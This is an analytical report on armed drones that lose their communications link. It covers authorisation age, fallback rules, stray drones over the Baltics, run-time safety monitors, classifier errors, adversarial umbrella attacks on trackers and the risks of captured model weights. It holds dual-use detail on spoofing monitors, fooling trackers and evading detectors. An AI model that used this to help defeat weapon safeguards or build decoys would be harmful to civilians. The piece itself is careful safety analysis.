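If the link fails after an operator has chosen a target, continuing the attack is easier to justify, provided that the drone stays locked on the target and will reach it soon. Waiting can be worse than either attacking or aborting, because a drone that circles for ten minutes and then strikes is acting on a ten-minute-old decision. A drone that waits should need fresh permission before it attacks.

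In the last few seconds before impact, the decision to attack is still recent, and turning away can also be dangerous. A drone that swerves off a truck at high speed may hit a house that nobody has assessed. The software also needs time to notice the failure. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers about 83 metres in the three seconds *DesCert* allows before declaring a lost link. A shorter delay would leave more room to abort, but the software would then treat more brief dropouts as failures. Continuing is therefore usually the better default at this stage. If the lock breaks or the software detects a reason to stop, the drone should turn towards ground the crew checked beforehand, if any is within reach.

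### How an authorisation ages

An authorisation depends on what someone saw at a particular time. Bode and Watts point out that conditions may change after a loitering munition is launched and before it requests permission to strike. If the link fails, conditions can keep changing without anyone seeing it.

Suppose civilians enter a target area at random, twice an hour on average, a rate invented to keep the arithmetic easy. If arrivals are independent and the rate is constant, the chance that at least one person has arrived *t* hours after a human last looked at the area is 1 − exp(−2*t*). This is about 1% after 20 seconds, 15% after 5 minutes and 63% after 30 minutes.

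Real arrivals are less regular. A bus brings 30 people at once, a market opens at eight, and shelling empties a street or drives people into a particular cellar. The model also assumes that the last look was accurate and missed nobody. It doesn't account for how many people are at risk or for the target moving, though it may drive into a village.

The formula also leaves out departures, so it may overstate the risk of long delays. If visits last ten minutes on average, the chance that someone is present at a given moment levels off at about 28%, while the chance that someone has arrived at some point keeps rising towards 100%. Where people arrive and stay, as in a shelter, the original formula works better.

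Solving the formula for time gives a time limit. If *r* is the number of arrivals per hour and *p* is the highest acceptable chance that someone has arrived, the limit is −ln(1 − *p*)/*r* hours.

| Average arrivals | Limit for a 1% chance | Limit for a 5% chance | Limit for a 15% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 14 minutes | 74 minutes | Nearly 4 hours |
| Twice an hour | 18 seconds | 92 seconds | 5 minutes |
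| Every three minutes | 2 seconds | 9 seconds | 29 seconds |

The law sets no such percentage, and an acceptable figure would depend on the target and the likely harm. But the table shows why a single time limit for every mission makes little sense. Battery life is also a poor basis for a time limit, because it has no bearing on when civilians might arrive.

The age of an authorisation should be measured from the operator's last useful look at the target, which may come before the link fails. If the video froze 40 seconds before the command channel went dead, the authorisation is already 40 seconds old when the link is lost. It continues to age while the weapon circles. Officials at the maker of Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, an anti-radar munition, say it can loiter for more than 500 kilometres in case a radar that has switched off comes back on. At the speed implied by its advertised range and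 endurance, that takes two and a half hours. The chance that a civilian has arrived in that time is about 10% if arrivals average one a day, and over 99% if they average two an hour. So a wait that long might be acceptable over an isolated radar site, but not over a town.

### What an enemy can do with a predictable fallback

Air traffic controllers need to know what a drone will do after losing contact, but an enemy who knows this can use jamming to trigger that behavior. If the drone returns, the enemy has stopped the attack without firing a shot and may be able to follow the drone back to its crew. A drone that lands might be captured with its memory intact, and one that hovers is an easier target. If the drone is programmed to self-destruct, the enemy can destroy it by jamming, possibly over people's homes.

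False navigation signals make this worse, because a drone trying to return to base or reach a ditching area may go somewhere else if it accepts a false position. An attacker who repeatedly interrupts the link can also exploit rules like the one in *DesCert*, which sends a drone home after several bad connections. That rule is sensible for a civil drone with a faulty radio, but it relies on nobody causing the faults on purpose.

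If a drone continues its mission after losing its link, a jammer has less influence over where it goes. But the jamming may also block an order to call off the strike, which may endanger the defender's own civilians. The attacker remains responsible for having launched a weapon that continues without contact.

An enemy can also exploit rules that protect civilians. Bode and Watts quote Jack McDonald's view that an opponent facing autonomous systems benefits most from "clutter" that impedes their use. A drone that breaks off whenever it detects civilians may encourage an enemy to park its vehicles among them. The law forbids using civilians as shields, but the attacker's duties still apply if the enemy does so. If the drone were not required to break off, civilians would suffer for the enemy's conduct.

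Keeping the fallback secret helps only for a while, because the enemy can jam many drones and watch what they do. A more durable approach is to choose a fallback that would be tolerable even if the enemy could trigger it at will. Having the drone turn back wastes a flight but is usually tolerable, whereas having it explode wherever it loses the signal is not.

### Armed drones in the wrong country

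In 2026 Ukrainian long-range drones repeatedly strayed into NATO countries. These drones are larger than FPV drones, and public accounts do not establish whether they had a communications link. The incidents still show what can happen when a drone's navigation fails and nobody corrects it.

On 25 March a drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 kilometres from the Russian port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking that night. Nobody was hurt. Estonia's military commander said with fairly high confidence that the drone was carrying explosives and was either an attack drone or a decoy. Another drone had detonated in south-eastern Latvia about an hour earlier, Military Times reports.

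Stray drones also hit empty fuel tanks in Latvia, according to KURV's *Europe Faces Stray Ukrainian Drones As Kyiv Targets Russian Oil Exports*. A dispute over how officials handled the incursions brought down the Latvian government in May. On 19 May a Romanian fighter shot down a drone over Estonia about 15 minutes after it crossed the border. An alert in Latvia the same day stopped trains and school exams, according to Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026).

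At least four drones entered Baltic airspace on the night before 11 November, according to Sytas and Golubkova (2026) in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*. NATO jets tried twice to shoot down one of them over Lithuania and failed, Euronews reported in *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026).

By early December, Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace 39 times on 12 days, and six had fallen on Estonian territory, according to Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem. He said route-planning errors, technical faults or Russian air defences, including electronic interference, could be responsible, Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) reports. Ukraine blames Russian electronic warfare. Moscow accuses Ukraine of using NATO airspace as cover, according to Hindustan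 Times' *Latvia says NATO jets activated after brief airspace threat*, but Herem said the surviving drone parts gave no evidence that Ukraine had chosen such routes deliberately. Military Times found it unclear whether Russia was steering drones into NATO countries or just defending its ports.

On a long flight, a small heading error alone can carry a drone across a border. Some targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine, and over that distance an uncorrected error of three degrees puts a drone about 52 kilometres off course. Herem noted that Ukraine had sent thousands of drones against targets near Estonia, so the 39 entries are a small share of flights. But at an error rate of 1%, a force that launches 100 drones in a night should still expect one to stray.

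A rule to self-destruct at the border would not reliably stop drones that are receiving false positions, but a timer could help. If a drone should have reached its target by 3:30 and is still flying at 3:45, something has probably gone wrong. The timer could then disarm the warhead, so that the airframe would still fall but would not explode. However, the timer must allow for headwinds, and most of the drones stayed in Estonian airspace for only minutes, so the timer might expire too late.

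Outsiders often cannot tell whether a fallback has worked. On 1 September, a drone flew towards the Estonian city of Narva but turned back towards Russia before reaching the border (Myronyshena, *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*, 2026). The turn could have been part of its route, an operator's correction or the effect of interference.

### Would aborting make the weapon useless?

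A drone that aborts whenever its signal drops will often fail in a heavily jammed area, and critics of a strict abort rule argue that this would make the weapon useless under jamming. But how much the rule reduces the drone's effectiveness depends on when the signal drops.

In a hypothetical group of 100 drones, 20 keep their link until impact, 50 lose it in the last ten seconds, after an operator has chosen a target, and 30 lose it earlier. If every drone that loses its link must abort, only 20 attacks go ahead. If drones may continue against a chosen target when the link fails in the last ten seconds, 70 go ahead. Letting the other 30 search for targets adds at most 30 more attacks, and these involve the least human judgement.

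Suppose instead that jammers at the front line cut the link earlier, so that of 100 drones, 60 lose it before anyone has chosen a target, only 20 lose it in the last ten seconds, and 20 keep it. A rule that lets drones continue only against targets a person has already chosen would then permit 40 attacks. This makes the military case for weapons that search for their own targets much stronger, although relays or fibre-optic cables might restore many of the lost attacks while keeping target selection in human hands.

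Even a drone that is allowed to continue after losing its link may be unable to. In a June 2025 trial in Alaska, two prototype American loitering munitions failed quickly when jamming and spoofing disabled their satellite navigation, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Alaska Trial Exposes GPS Jamming Vulnerabilities in U.S. Attack Drone Programs* (2025). A more permissive fallback would not have prevented those failures. Aborting a flight also wastes less if the drone can return and fly again, which most cheap one-way drones cannot do.

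The objection therefore defeats a rule that every lost link must end the attack, but not a rule that depends on timing. Under a timing rule, a drone could continue for a few seconds against a target a person had just checked, but would break off if it lost its lock on the target or the authorisation got too old. Some attacks would still be lost, mostly where jamming starts early. To carry out those attacks too, a commander would have to justify sending a weapon that searches for targets by itself, with time and area limits suited to how often civilians pass through.

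## How can its behaviour be kept correct when nobody is watching?

A rule that lets a drone continue for a few seconds, but makes it break off if its lock fails, works only if the drone's software applies it correctly. The software that finds and follows objects is too complicated to check in every possible situation. Aircraft engineers have a similar problem with advanced flight controls, and they often add a second, much simpler program that can overrule the first.

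### A simple check on complicated software

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces run-time assurance, in which a program checks a system while it is operating and overrides unsafe commands. Its example is a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. In less than ten seconds the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS, an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

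The primary controller operates the machine and can be a person, an autopilot or a neural network. A monitor compares the machine's state, such as its position and speed, with fixed limits. If the machine is about to cross a limit, a backup controller takes over and carries out a simple manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance. Engineers call a system that switches completely from one controller to the other a Simplex architecture. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. A complex controller flies the aircraft, and a second controller uses the control laws of the older 747 to keep it within the limits of that simpler design.

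The monitor has to act before the machine reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop. A fixed-wing drone has the same problem at the edge of its permitted area. The radius of a level turn is *v*²/(*g* tan *φ*), where *v* is speed, *g* is gravity and *φ* is the bank angle. At 100 kilometres an hour and a bank of 45 degrees, that is about 79 metres, so a drone flying straight at the boundary must start turning at least that far inside it. If its satellite receiver updates once a second, it may also fly 28 metres between readings. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) reports a test of a system for keeping drones inside a boundary, in which the wait for a reading accounted for about 1,000 of the 1,033 milliseconds the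 system took to respond.

The great advantage of this design is that the monitor does not depend on how the primary controller works. Engineers need to verify only the monitor and the backup, and they don't have to repeat that work whenever somebody retrains the neural network. That suits cheap drones, whose software changes often. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance is "not a panacea". It adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for a cyberattack, and designers still need some confidence in the primary controller. Because the monitor itself must be verified, many engineers want the switching logic to be very simple. Drone makers also can't buy run-time assurance as a standard part. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that designers must work out the switching rule for each use.

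Some design choices that suit the F-16 would be wrong for a weapon out of contact. If a subsystem that supports Auto GCAS fails, Auto GCAS must not intervene, because a pilot is normally still flying the aircraft. An unattended drone has no pilot, so if its monitor fails, the warhead should stay safe or the attack should end. If the monitor blocks an attack when the drone leaves its area but allows it again as soon as the position reading moves back inside, one bad reading could restore the permission. Blocking the attack for the rest of the flight would be safer.

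False alarms could lead people to disable a safety system. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Drone crews whose oversensitive monitor stops good attacks would be tempted to do the same, and they could disable it before launch with nobody in the air to notice.

### Which limits can software check?

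A monitor needs a measurement that it can compare with a number or a list. Some authorisation limits provide one, and others do not.

| Limit | What the monitor can use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | An onboard timer | The crew may have entered the wrong limit |
| Altitude | Air pressure or a height sensor | Pressure does not give height above hills or buildings |
| Area | The drone's estimate of its position | Jamming, spoofing and drift |
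| Target type | The classifier's label | The label may be wrong |
| No civilians, wounded or surrendering people | No direct measurement | The answer depends on conduct and context |

The timer should start at launch and not rely on satellite time, which a spoofer can falsify along with the position. The monitor can confirm that "tank" is on the list of permitted targets, but not that the object is a tank.

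No sensor measures whether a person is a civilian. A farmer and a soldier out of uniform may look identical from 100 metres up, and the difference lies in what they are doing and why. Surrender is no easier to detect, because someone who raises both arms may be giving up, waving to a friend or shielding their face from the drone. A designer could train another neural network to look for such gestures, but that would add a second complicated classifier rather than a simple check that engineers can verify.

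*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends run-time assurance from control to perception, the software that interprets sensor data. It notes that running several copies of a learned component gives limited protection because the copies can share the same faults, and that using different algorithms or sensors reduces this risk. This approach is promising for detecting whether something is in a vehicle's path, because a distance sensor can help with that, but a distance sensor cannot show whether the object is a combatant.

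Commanders can sometimes replace a rule that software can't check with one that it can. For example, if they draw the search area to exclude a village, the monitor has to check only the drone's position, not the status of everyone who lives there. This protection depends on accurate position data.

### When the position is false

Spoofing has already interfered with American border-protection drones near Mexico, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026). If spoofing gave an armed drone a false position inside the authorised area, its monitor could work as designed and still permit a strike outside that area. A mathematical proof that the monitor compares its inputs correctly would not prevent this, because the position it receives is wrong. The 2026 boundary test relied on GPS and left resistance to spoofing for future work.

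Drones flying in a group can check their positions against one another, but this check misses a false signal that moves every drone's reported position by the same amount in the same direction, because the distances between them stay the same. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) shows that the group needs an independent reference to detect such a shift. In its method, a few drones with trusted positions correct the rest. In one test, this cut an error of about 10 metres to 0.39 metres for the drones without a reference of their own. The references can also drift, which limits how small a shift the group can detect.

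A drone flying alone can check its satellite position against its inertial sensors or camera images of the ground. A large disagreement shows that something is wrong, but not always which source is at fault. The 2026 survey recommends research on flight software that changes its level of autonomy or its mission when it detects signs of spoofing. For a weapon, the cautious response would be to withdraw permission to attack.

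The monitor can also allow for uncertainty about the drone's position by shrinking the permitted area. Suppose a commander authorises a strip of land 4 kilometres long and 500 metres wide, and the drone's position may be wrong by up to 200 metres. To be sure of staying inside it, the drone must keep 200 metres from every edge, which leaves a strip 3.6 kilometres long and 100 metres wide, or 18% of the original area. Once the possible error reaches 250 metres, the drone may not attack anywhere. This rule would be unpopular with crews under heavy jamming, but without it the area limit becomes weaker the longer the drone is out of contact.

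### Why classifiers fail in new conditions

Even inside the right area, the drone depends on its classifier. Developers commonly split their pictures at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. The test pictures then come from the same places, seasons and cameras as the training pictures, so a high score is weak evidence of how the model will perform in other conditions. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describe how accuracy can fall as a war changes the surroundings or when armies change their uniforms. Their paper is polemical and reports no tests. Some of its warnings, such as weapons that resist being shut down, are speculative, and nothing in the combat record of small drones resembles them. But loss of accuracy in changed conditions is a familiar problem in machine learning.

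A classifier that has only the categories tank, lorry and bus will label a combine harvester as one of the three, possibly with a high confidence score. Designers commonly address this by having the classifier give no answer when its confidence is below a threshold, or by measuring how much an image differs from the training pictures and rejecting it if the difference is too large.

Abstention only helps if the software is less confident when it is wrong. Detecting unfamiliar images has a different weakness, because an image's unfamiliarity doesn't show whether an attack would be a mistake. Fresh snow may make a lawful target look unfamiliar, while a civilian lorry of the same model as an army lorry may look familiar. With no operator to review doubtful cases, the drone has to refrain from attacking whenever it is unsure. It might then hardly ever attack over a battlefield full of smoke and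 burnt vehicles, and its users would be under pressure to make the check less strict.

### What FlyTrap showed

Deliberate deception is harder to handle than bad weather. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a study for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, examined consumer-type drones that use a camera to follow a person at a fixed distance. When the person opened an umbrella printed with a specially designed pattern, the tracking software misjudged the distance and the drone came closer, in some cases close enough to be caught in a net or to crash.

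The study's main result, a 100% success rate, comes from tests under favourable conditions. The researchers, from the University of California, Irvine, had full knowledge of the tracking models. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone towards the umbrella by hand and stopped where the software would have stopped. The team ran this test from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres. It counted a run as a successful capture if the drone ended within 9 metres of the umbrella, although some runs began closer than that. The crash test was much stricter, requiring the drone to come within half a metre. The improved version of the pattern passed the crash test in every run against both models the team tried it on, while the earlier version never passed.

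The team then flew three commercial drones whose software it had not seen, ten times each. Only one of the umbrella designs worked on them. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away and came within 9 metres in six flights and within 6 metres in three, but never crashed. The DJI Neo crashed in six flights and the HoverAir X1 in eight; both normally follow at about 2 metres. Ten flights is a small sample, so six successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

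These drones were not weapons, and DJI says it does not intend its products for military use, according to *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method*. An attack drone is supposed to close on its target, so being drawn closer is not necessarily a malfunction. The more relevant finding is that the software kept tracking the wrong thing. In one flight, the DJI tracker had settled on a small patch of the umbrella. A rule that ends an attack when the lock breaks would not help there, because the software would still report a lock. Most of the evidence comes from distances under 20 metres, so it is unclear how serious the problem would be for a munition that locks on from hundreds of metres away. An enemy who has copied the model weights from a captured drone could also prepare such a deception more easily.

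Xie and colleagues also tested three published detectors that look for inconsistencies in what a camera system reports. The first raised an alarm about 61% of the time against the basic pattern, but only 3% of the time after the team redesigned the pattern to avoid detection. The second detector's alarm rate fell from 89% to 52%. It also raised an alarm 66% of the time for an ordinary umbrella, more often than for the redesigned attack. The third missed the attack at every setting the team tried. The team had to adapt the second detector and rebuild part of it, so the original might do somewhat better. Still, a detector's score against an earlier attack is poor evidence of how it will perform against an opponent who has studied it.

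### Why half the alarms can be wrong

A classifier can also be accurate by ordinary standards and still be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose a drone sees 10,000 objects over many flights, and 200 of them (2%) are lawful targets. Its classifier flags 95% of the lawful targets and 2% of everything else. It therefore flags 190 lawful targets and 196 other objects, so only about 49% of the objects it flags are lawful targets. Even a low false-alarm rate produces this many errors because it applies to 9,800 objects.

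Suppose an operator reviews each alarm over the link, rejects nine in ten of the false ones and never rejects a true one. About 20 false alarms remain alongside the 190 true ones, so the share of alarms that are correct rises to about 91%. If the link fails, nobody reviews the alarms and the share falls back to 49%. A one-way drone that attacks the first object it flags would then hit the wrong target about half the time, and that target could be a wreck, a haystack or a school bus.

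The same classifier does much better or worse in other places:

| Share of objects that are lawful targets | Alarms that are right, software alone | Alarms that are right, with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (an enemy vehicle park) | 98% | 99.8% |
| 2% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.2% (a busy town) | 9% | 49% |

This is a strong argument for tight limits on area, because sending the drone where almost everything is a lawful target can protect civilians more than the reviewer does. It also shows why a manufacturer's single accuracy figure is nearly meaningless without a description of the scene.

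Abstaining when unsure can partly make up for the reviewer's absence, but the drone will miss more lawful targets. If a stricter threshold cut false alarms to 0.2% but reduced detection to 70%, about 88% of the alarms would be right, and the drone would miss 50 of the 190 lawful targets it would otherwise have flagged. These figures are invented, and no threshold guarantees such a good trade-off. They also assume that errors are independent. In practice, if the software mistakes one tractor for a tank, it will probably make the same mistake with the next tractor of that model, and looking at the same tractor for longer may not help.

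### The Patriot and the Tornado

The reviewer in this example is also better than many real ones. On 22 March 2003, an American Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew. According to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, the Patriot's computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew checked for a signal identifying it as friendly, received no reply and fired in self-defence.

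The inquiry called the battery's operation "autonomous", meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. The crew still made the decision to fire, but they had about a minute, and the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the whole airspace. The inquiry considered that a fuller picture would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. According to an article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, the Tornado was flying as one of a pair, and the other aircraft's identification equipment was working. Knowing this would have given the crew a good reason to override the computer.

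The Tornado's identification equipment also had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery lacked the codes for a second, simpler identification mode, perhaps partly because it was isolated. The classification criteria were very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and not just the threat known to exist in Iraq. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

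The crew followed its rules of engagement, and the aircraft met every criterion for a hostile missile, so a run-time monitor that checked the launch against those criteria would have approved it. The base rate probably mattered too, because with so many coalition aircraft in the sky and few, if any, Iraqi missiles of this kind, even a small chance of misclassifying an aircraft could make most alarms false. The case is more than twenty years old and involved a large, crewed system, but it is unusually well documented. It shows that keeping a human in the decision gives limited protection when that human is cut off from the information needed to disagree with the machine.

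### Flights designed to be out of contact

American researchers have also tested systems meant to keep working without a link. In a three-week trial in Arizona, part of the CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a human commander gave a group of uncrewed aircraft their objectives, and testers then cut off communications and GPS. Up to six of the aircraft were real and 24 were simulated, as were the air defences. DARPA announced in 2019 that the aircraft had shared out tasks and dealt with targets that appeared unexpectedly. The trial is good evidence that software can keep a plan going without contact, but much weaker evidence about whether it can distinguish civilians from soldiers, which the trial was not designed to measure.

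The US Air Force's Golden Horde programme went further and released real weapons. On 15 December 2020 an F-16 dropped two small guided bombs that could communicate with each other. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first-ever collaborative weapon technologies*, the bombs detected a GPS jammer, but it was not the highest-priority target under the rules a mission planner had loaded beforehand. The bombs then identified two higher-priority targets but did not steer towards them, because someone had loaded the wrong software and the new guidance commands did not reach the navigation system. The bombs hit a fail-safe location instead.

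The laboratory emphasised the milestone, while Janes' *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration* called the test only a partial success. Both descriptions are fair, because the bombs missed their intended targets but their fallback worked. They missed because of a mundane error unrelated to the quality of their decisions. When the new commands failed to arrive, the weapons already had an acceptable place to go, and this fallback did not depend on the part that had failed.

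A second flight in February 2021 used four weapons. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration* stresses that the technology lets them respond to changes in real time without human intervention. In the final test that May, two F-16s released six weapons together and the programme met all three of its objectives, according to the laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021). The whole series used twelve weapons, enough to show that the idea can work but far too few to estimate how often it fails.

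### Testing for rare events

If a weapon fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If testers see no failures, they can be 95% confident that *p* is below the value that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. To show with the same confidence that a drone makes a certain kind of mistake less than once in 1,000 flights, they need about 3,000 flights without one. If the mistake happens once, they need about 4,700 flights in total.

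Real tests of small drones fall far short of this. In the Ukrainian procurement trial of September 2026, each team had at most three attempts, and three hits out of three would still be consistent with a drone that misses 63% of the time. Civil aviation's standard for the most dangerous failures is about one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that directly would take three billion hours, or some 340,000 years, so aircraft makers rely heavily on analysis of the design. This works for a simple monitor but much less well for a neural network with millions of weights.

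Testers can save effort by staging rare situations. Suppose a civilian vehicle stands beside the target in 2% of attacks. If the drone wrongly continues in fewer than 5% of such scenes, the mistake will happen in fewer than one attack in 1,000. Staging 59 scenes without a failure is enough to support the 5% figure. However, the calculation depends on knowing how often the situation occurs in a real war and on staging it realistically. Simulation makes it easy to run thousands of scenes, but these include only the dangers that somebody thought of. An enemy who finds a situation in which the drone fails half the time will also create it deliberately, so it will no longer be rare.

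### When the model changes after its review

A test result applies only to the version of the software that was tested. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of research workshops, concludes that assurance depends on context and is "not once-and-for-all". Developers of small drones may want to retrain a model every few weeks as the enemy changes its vehicles and camouflage, which would leave little time for thousands of trials.

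An update can raise a model's average accuracy and still be unsafe. Suppose the old model gets 50 of 1,000 test pictures wrong and the new one gets 40 wrong. If the old model got 15 of those 40 right, the update has fixed 25 mistakes and introduced 15. If most of the new mistakes are ambulances labelled as military lorries, the weapon is now more dangerous despite its better score. Reviewers therefore need to see which mistakes have changed, especially those that endanger protected people and objects.

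A verified monitor can be reused from one version to the next because its limits on time and area do not depend on the model, but the evidence about target recognition does not carry over. The first Golden Horde flight also shows that the weapon must have the right software installed. Checking before launch that the installed version is the approved one is much easier than testing a neural network, and it matters most for weapons that nobody can correct later.

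An approval can also go out of date when the software has not changed. Tests on summer farmland do not show that a model will work over the same fields under snow, or in a town to which the front has since moved. Topcu and colleagues want developers to state explicitly what their evidence guarantees and how sensitive it is to such changes. For a drone that will be out of contact, the authorisation limits should include the conditions under which that evidence holds, and the crew has to check them before launch.

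## What can an adversary learn from a captured drone?

A drone out of contact has to carry everything it needs for its attack, because nobody can send it a route or a target description in flight. If it comes down without exploding, whoever recovers it may get all of that too. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* describes a body under Ukraine's Defence Ministry whose specialists take recovered Russian weapons apart, trace the components to their makers and work out what each part does. Reconstructing a technology can take them months or years, and some chips are nearly impossible to decipher without information that manufacturers are often unwilling to share.

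Some of what an adversary learns from a captured drone loses its value within hours, and some may stay useful for years. Armies do not publish how quickly this information goes out of date, so the durations below are rough estimates.

| What the drone carries | What an enemy can learn or do | How long it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Communication keys | Read messages or forge commands, if other drones use the same key | Until the owner changes the key; longer for recorded messages |
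| Flight logs and launch point | Find where the crew worked | Hours for one crew, much longer for a depot |
| Stored maps and route | See which area and approach the planners chose | Until the plan changes |
| Target categories and authorisation limits | Know what the drone looks for, where and for how long | Until the next retraining or change of orders |
| Guidance software | Predict fallback behaviour and find faults | Months, or years for code that later versions keep |
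| Model weights | Run, test and retrain a working copy | For testing, until the owner replaces the model; for reuse, no fixed end |

### Keys, logs, maps and target lists

A captured key does the most damage when many drones share it. Suppose a brigade launches 50 drones a day with the same key, and the enemy captures 2% of them with their memory still readable. The chance that the enemy gets the key is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, on the first day and over 99.9% within a week. If each drone has its own key, a capture exposes only a drone that has already finished its flight, though the enemy may still be able to decrypt what the drone recorded in flight. There seems to be no well-documented public case of an army taking a key from a small captured drone and using it against others, but an army that had done this would have good reason to keep it secret.

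SIM cards are better documented. Each holds a secret key that identifies its user to a mobile network. Investigators recovered eight from drones that Russia launched in 2025, all from the prepaid brand of one Lithuanian operator, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine*. The operator found that buyers had activated the cards in 2024, but the cards could not be traced to anyone because Lithuania did not require identification for prepaid cards at the time.

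An autopilot's log typically records positions from take-off onwards, so the first entries show where the crew stood. In 2017, Devon Clark and colleagues at the University of New Haven recovered past GPS positions from the internal memory of a consumer drone. There is much less public evidence on military drones. Even a drone that keeps no log has to store its launch coordinates if it is set to return there when it loses contact, though it does not need them if it is set to continue or to ditch in a chosen area. A single launch point may be useless an hour later, once the crew has driven away, but launch points from twenty wrecks could show which woods or farm buildings crews keep going back to.

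The maps stored on a captured drone mostly show the captors' own territory, which they already know. The captors can learn more from which areas the planners chose to include. If the terrain images extend to a power station well beyond the place the drone attacked, the captors might expect a later strike there. That inference could be wrong, because crews may load the same large map for every mission.

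Defenders who recover a drone's list of target categories can concentrate on protecting those objects. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that defences in Zaporizhzhia, where investigators read an unencrypted module, now include plastic sheeting propped at odd angles around propane tanks to disrupt image recognition. It is unclear whether the sheeting works or whether the idea came from the module, but a city could take such a measure within days of learning what the drones look for.

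An enemy can learn from a captured drone's guidance software how the drone will respond to a lost link, without having to jam many drones and watch them. The software may also contain faults that affect every drone running the same version. Most military software builds on earlier versions, so a fault can remain through several updates if nobody notices it.

### Why model weights deserve separate treatment

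Weights are easy to copy. Bondar reports that the V2U, a Russian loitering munition said to pick its own targets, runs a trained version of YOLOv5, a publicly available model for finding objects in images. The small version of YOLOv5 has about 7 million weights, which take up about 14 megabytes at two bytes each, roughly as much as a few phone photographs. A copy works exactly as well as the original, and the owner may never find out about it.

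A captor might want to reuse the drone's model, which could save much of the work of gathering and labelling training data. The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models* reports that Ukraine's defence ministry has described a collection of millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights. Someone who has the weights of a model trained on such a collection can retrain them for a new task with far fewer images than training from scratch would need.

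A captured model is usually of limited use to its captor because it was trained to find the captor's own equipment. Russian developers, for example, train their models to recognise Ukrainian equipment, which Ukraine does not want its drones to attack. Some of that training would still be useful to Ukraine, since lorries and fuel tanks look much alike on both sides and the two armies share many Soviet designs. The model may be more useful to a third country or an armed group that has no combat footage of its own. These users could also leave out the authorisation limits, which are normally set separately from the model.

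The weights also let an enemy test the model without flying anything. At 30 images a second, one computer can run a model on about 2.6 million images in a day. Finding a rare mistake takes thousands of trials, which both the drone's owner and an enemy with the weights can run. The enemy would look for real vehicles that the model misses and harmless objects that it mistakes for targets. The misses would help it hide its equipment, and the false targets would help it build decoys. A decoy in a village could draw an attack there and endanger civilians.

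The public evidence on this comes from civilian models. In 2019, Simen Thys and colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium used their full access to an earlier YOLO model to design a printed pattern that would hide people from it. With the pattern added to a standard set of photographs, the software detected only about a quarter of the people it had found before. The FlyTrap umbrellas had their 100% success rate against models the researchers knew completely, and worked in only some flights against commercial drones whose software the researchers had not seen. That gap is consistent with weights being valuable to an attacker, but it doesn't cleanly measure their value because the two sets of tests also differed in other ways.

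An enemy might also learn something about the pictures used to train the drone's detector. In 2022, Niv Haim and colleagues at Israel's Weizmann Institute trained small networks on 500 pictures to tell vehicles from animals, then reconstructed recognisable training pictures from the weights alone. This result does not show that anyone could recover reconnaissance photographs from a detector trained on a million pictures.

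An adversary can more easily test whether a particular picture was in the training set. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tried this in 2022 on a classifier of small everyday photographs, using only its outputs, not its weights. They identified about 8% of the training pictures while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 of the others. If an analyst had 10,000 candidate pictures, of which 100 were in the training set, these rates would give about eight correct hits and ten false ones. For most captured drones, the list of target categories probably reveals more than either method would.

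### The RQ-170 and its copies

The best-known capture of a drone was in December 2011, when Iran obtained an American RQ-170 Sentinel largely intact. The CIA was using the unarmed stealth aircraft for spying. It is far larger than the weapons discussed here, but the case is relevant because the dispute over the aircraft's loss concerns a broken communications link.

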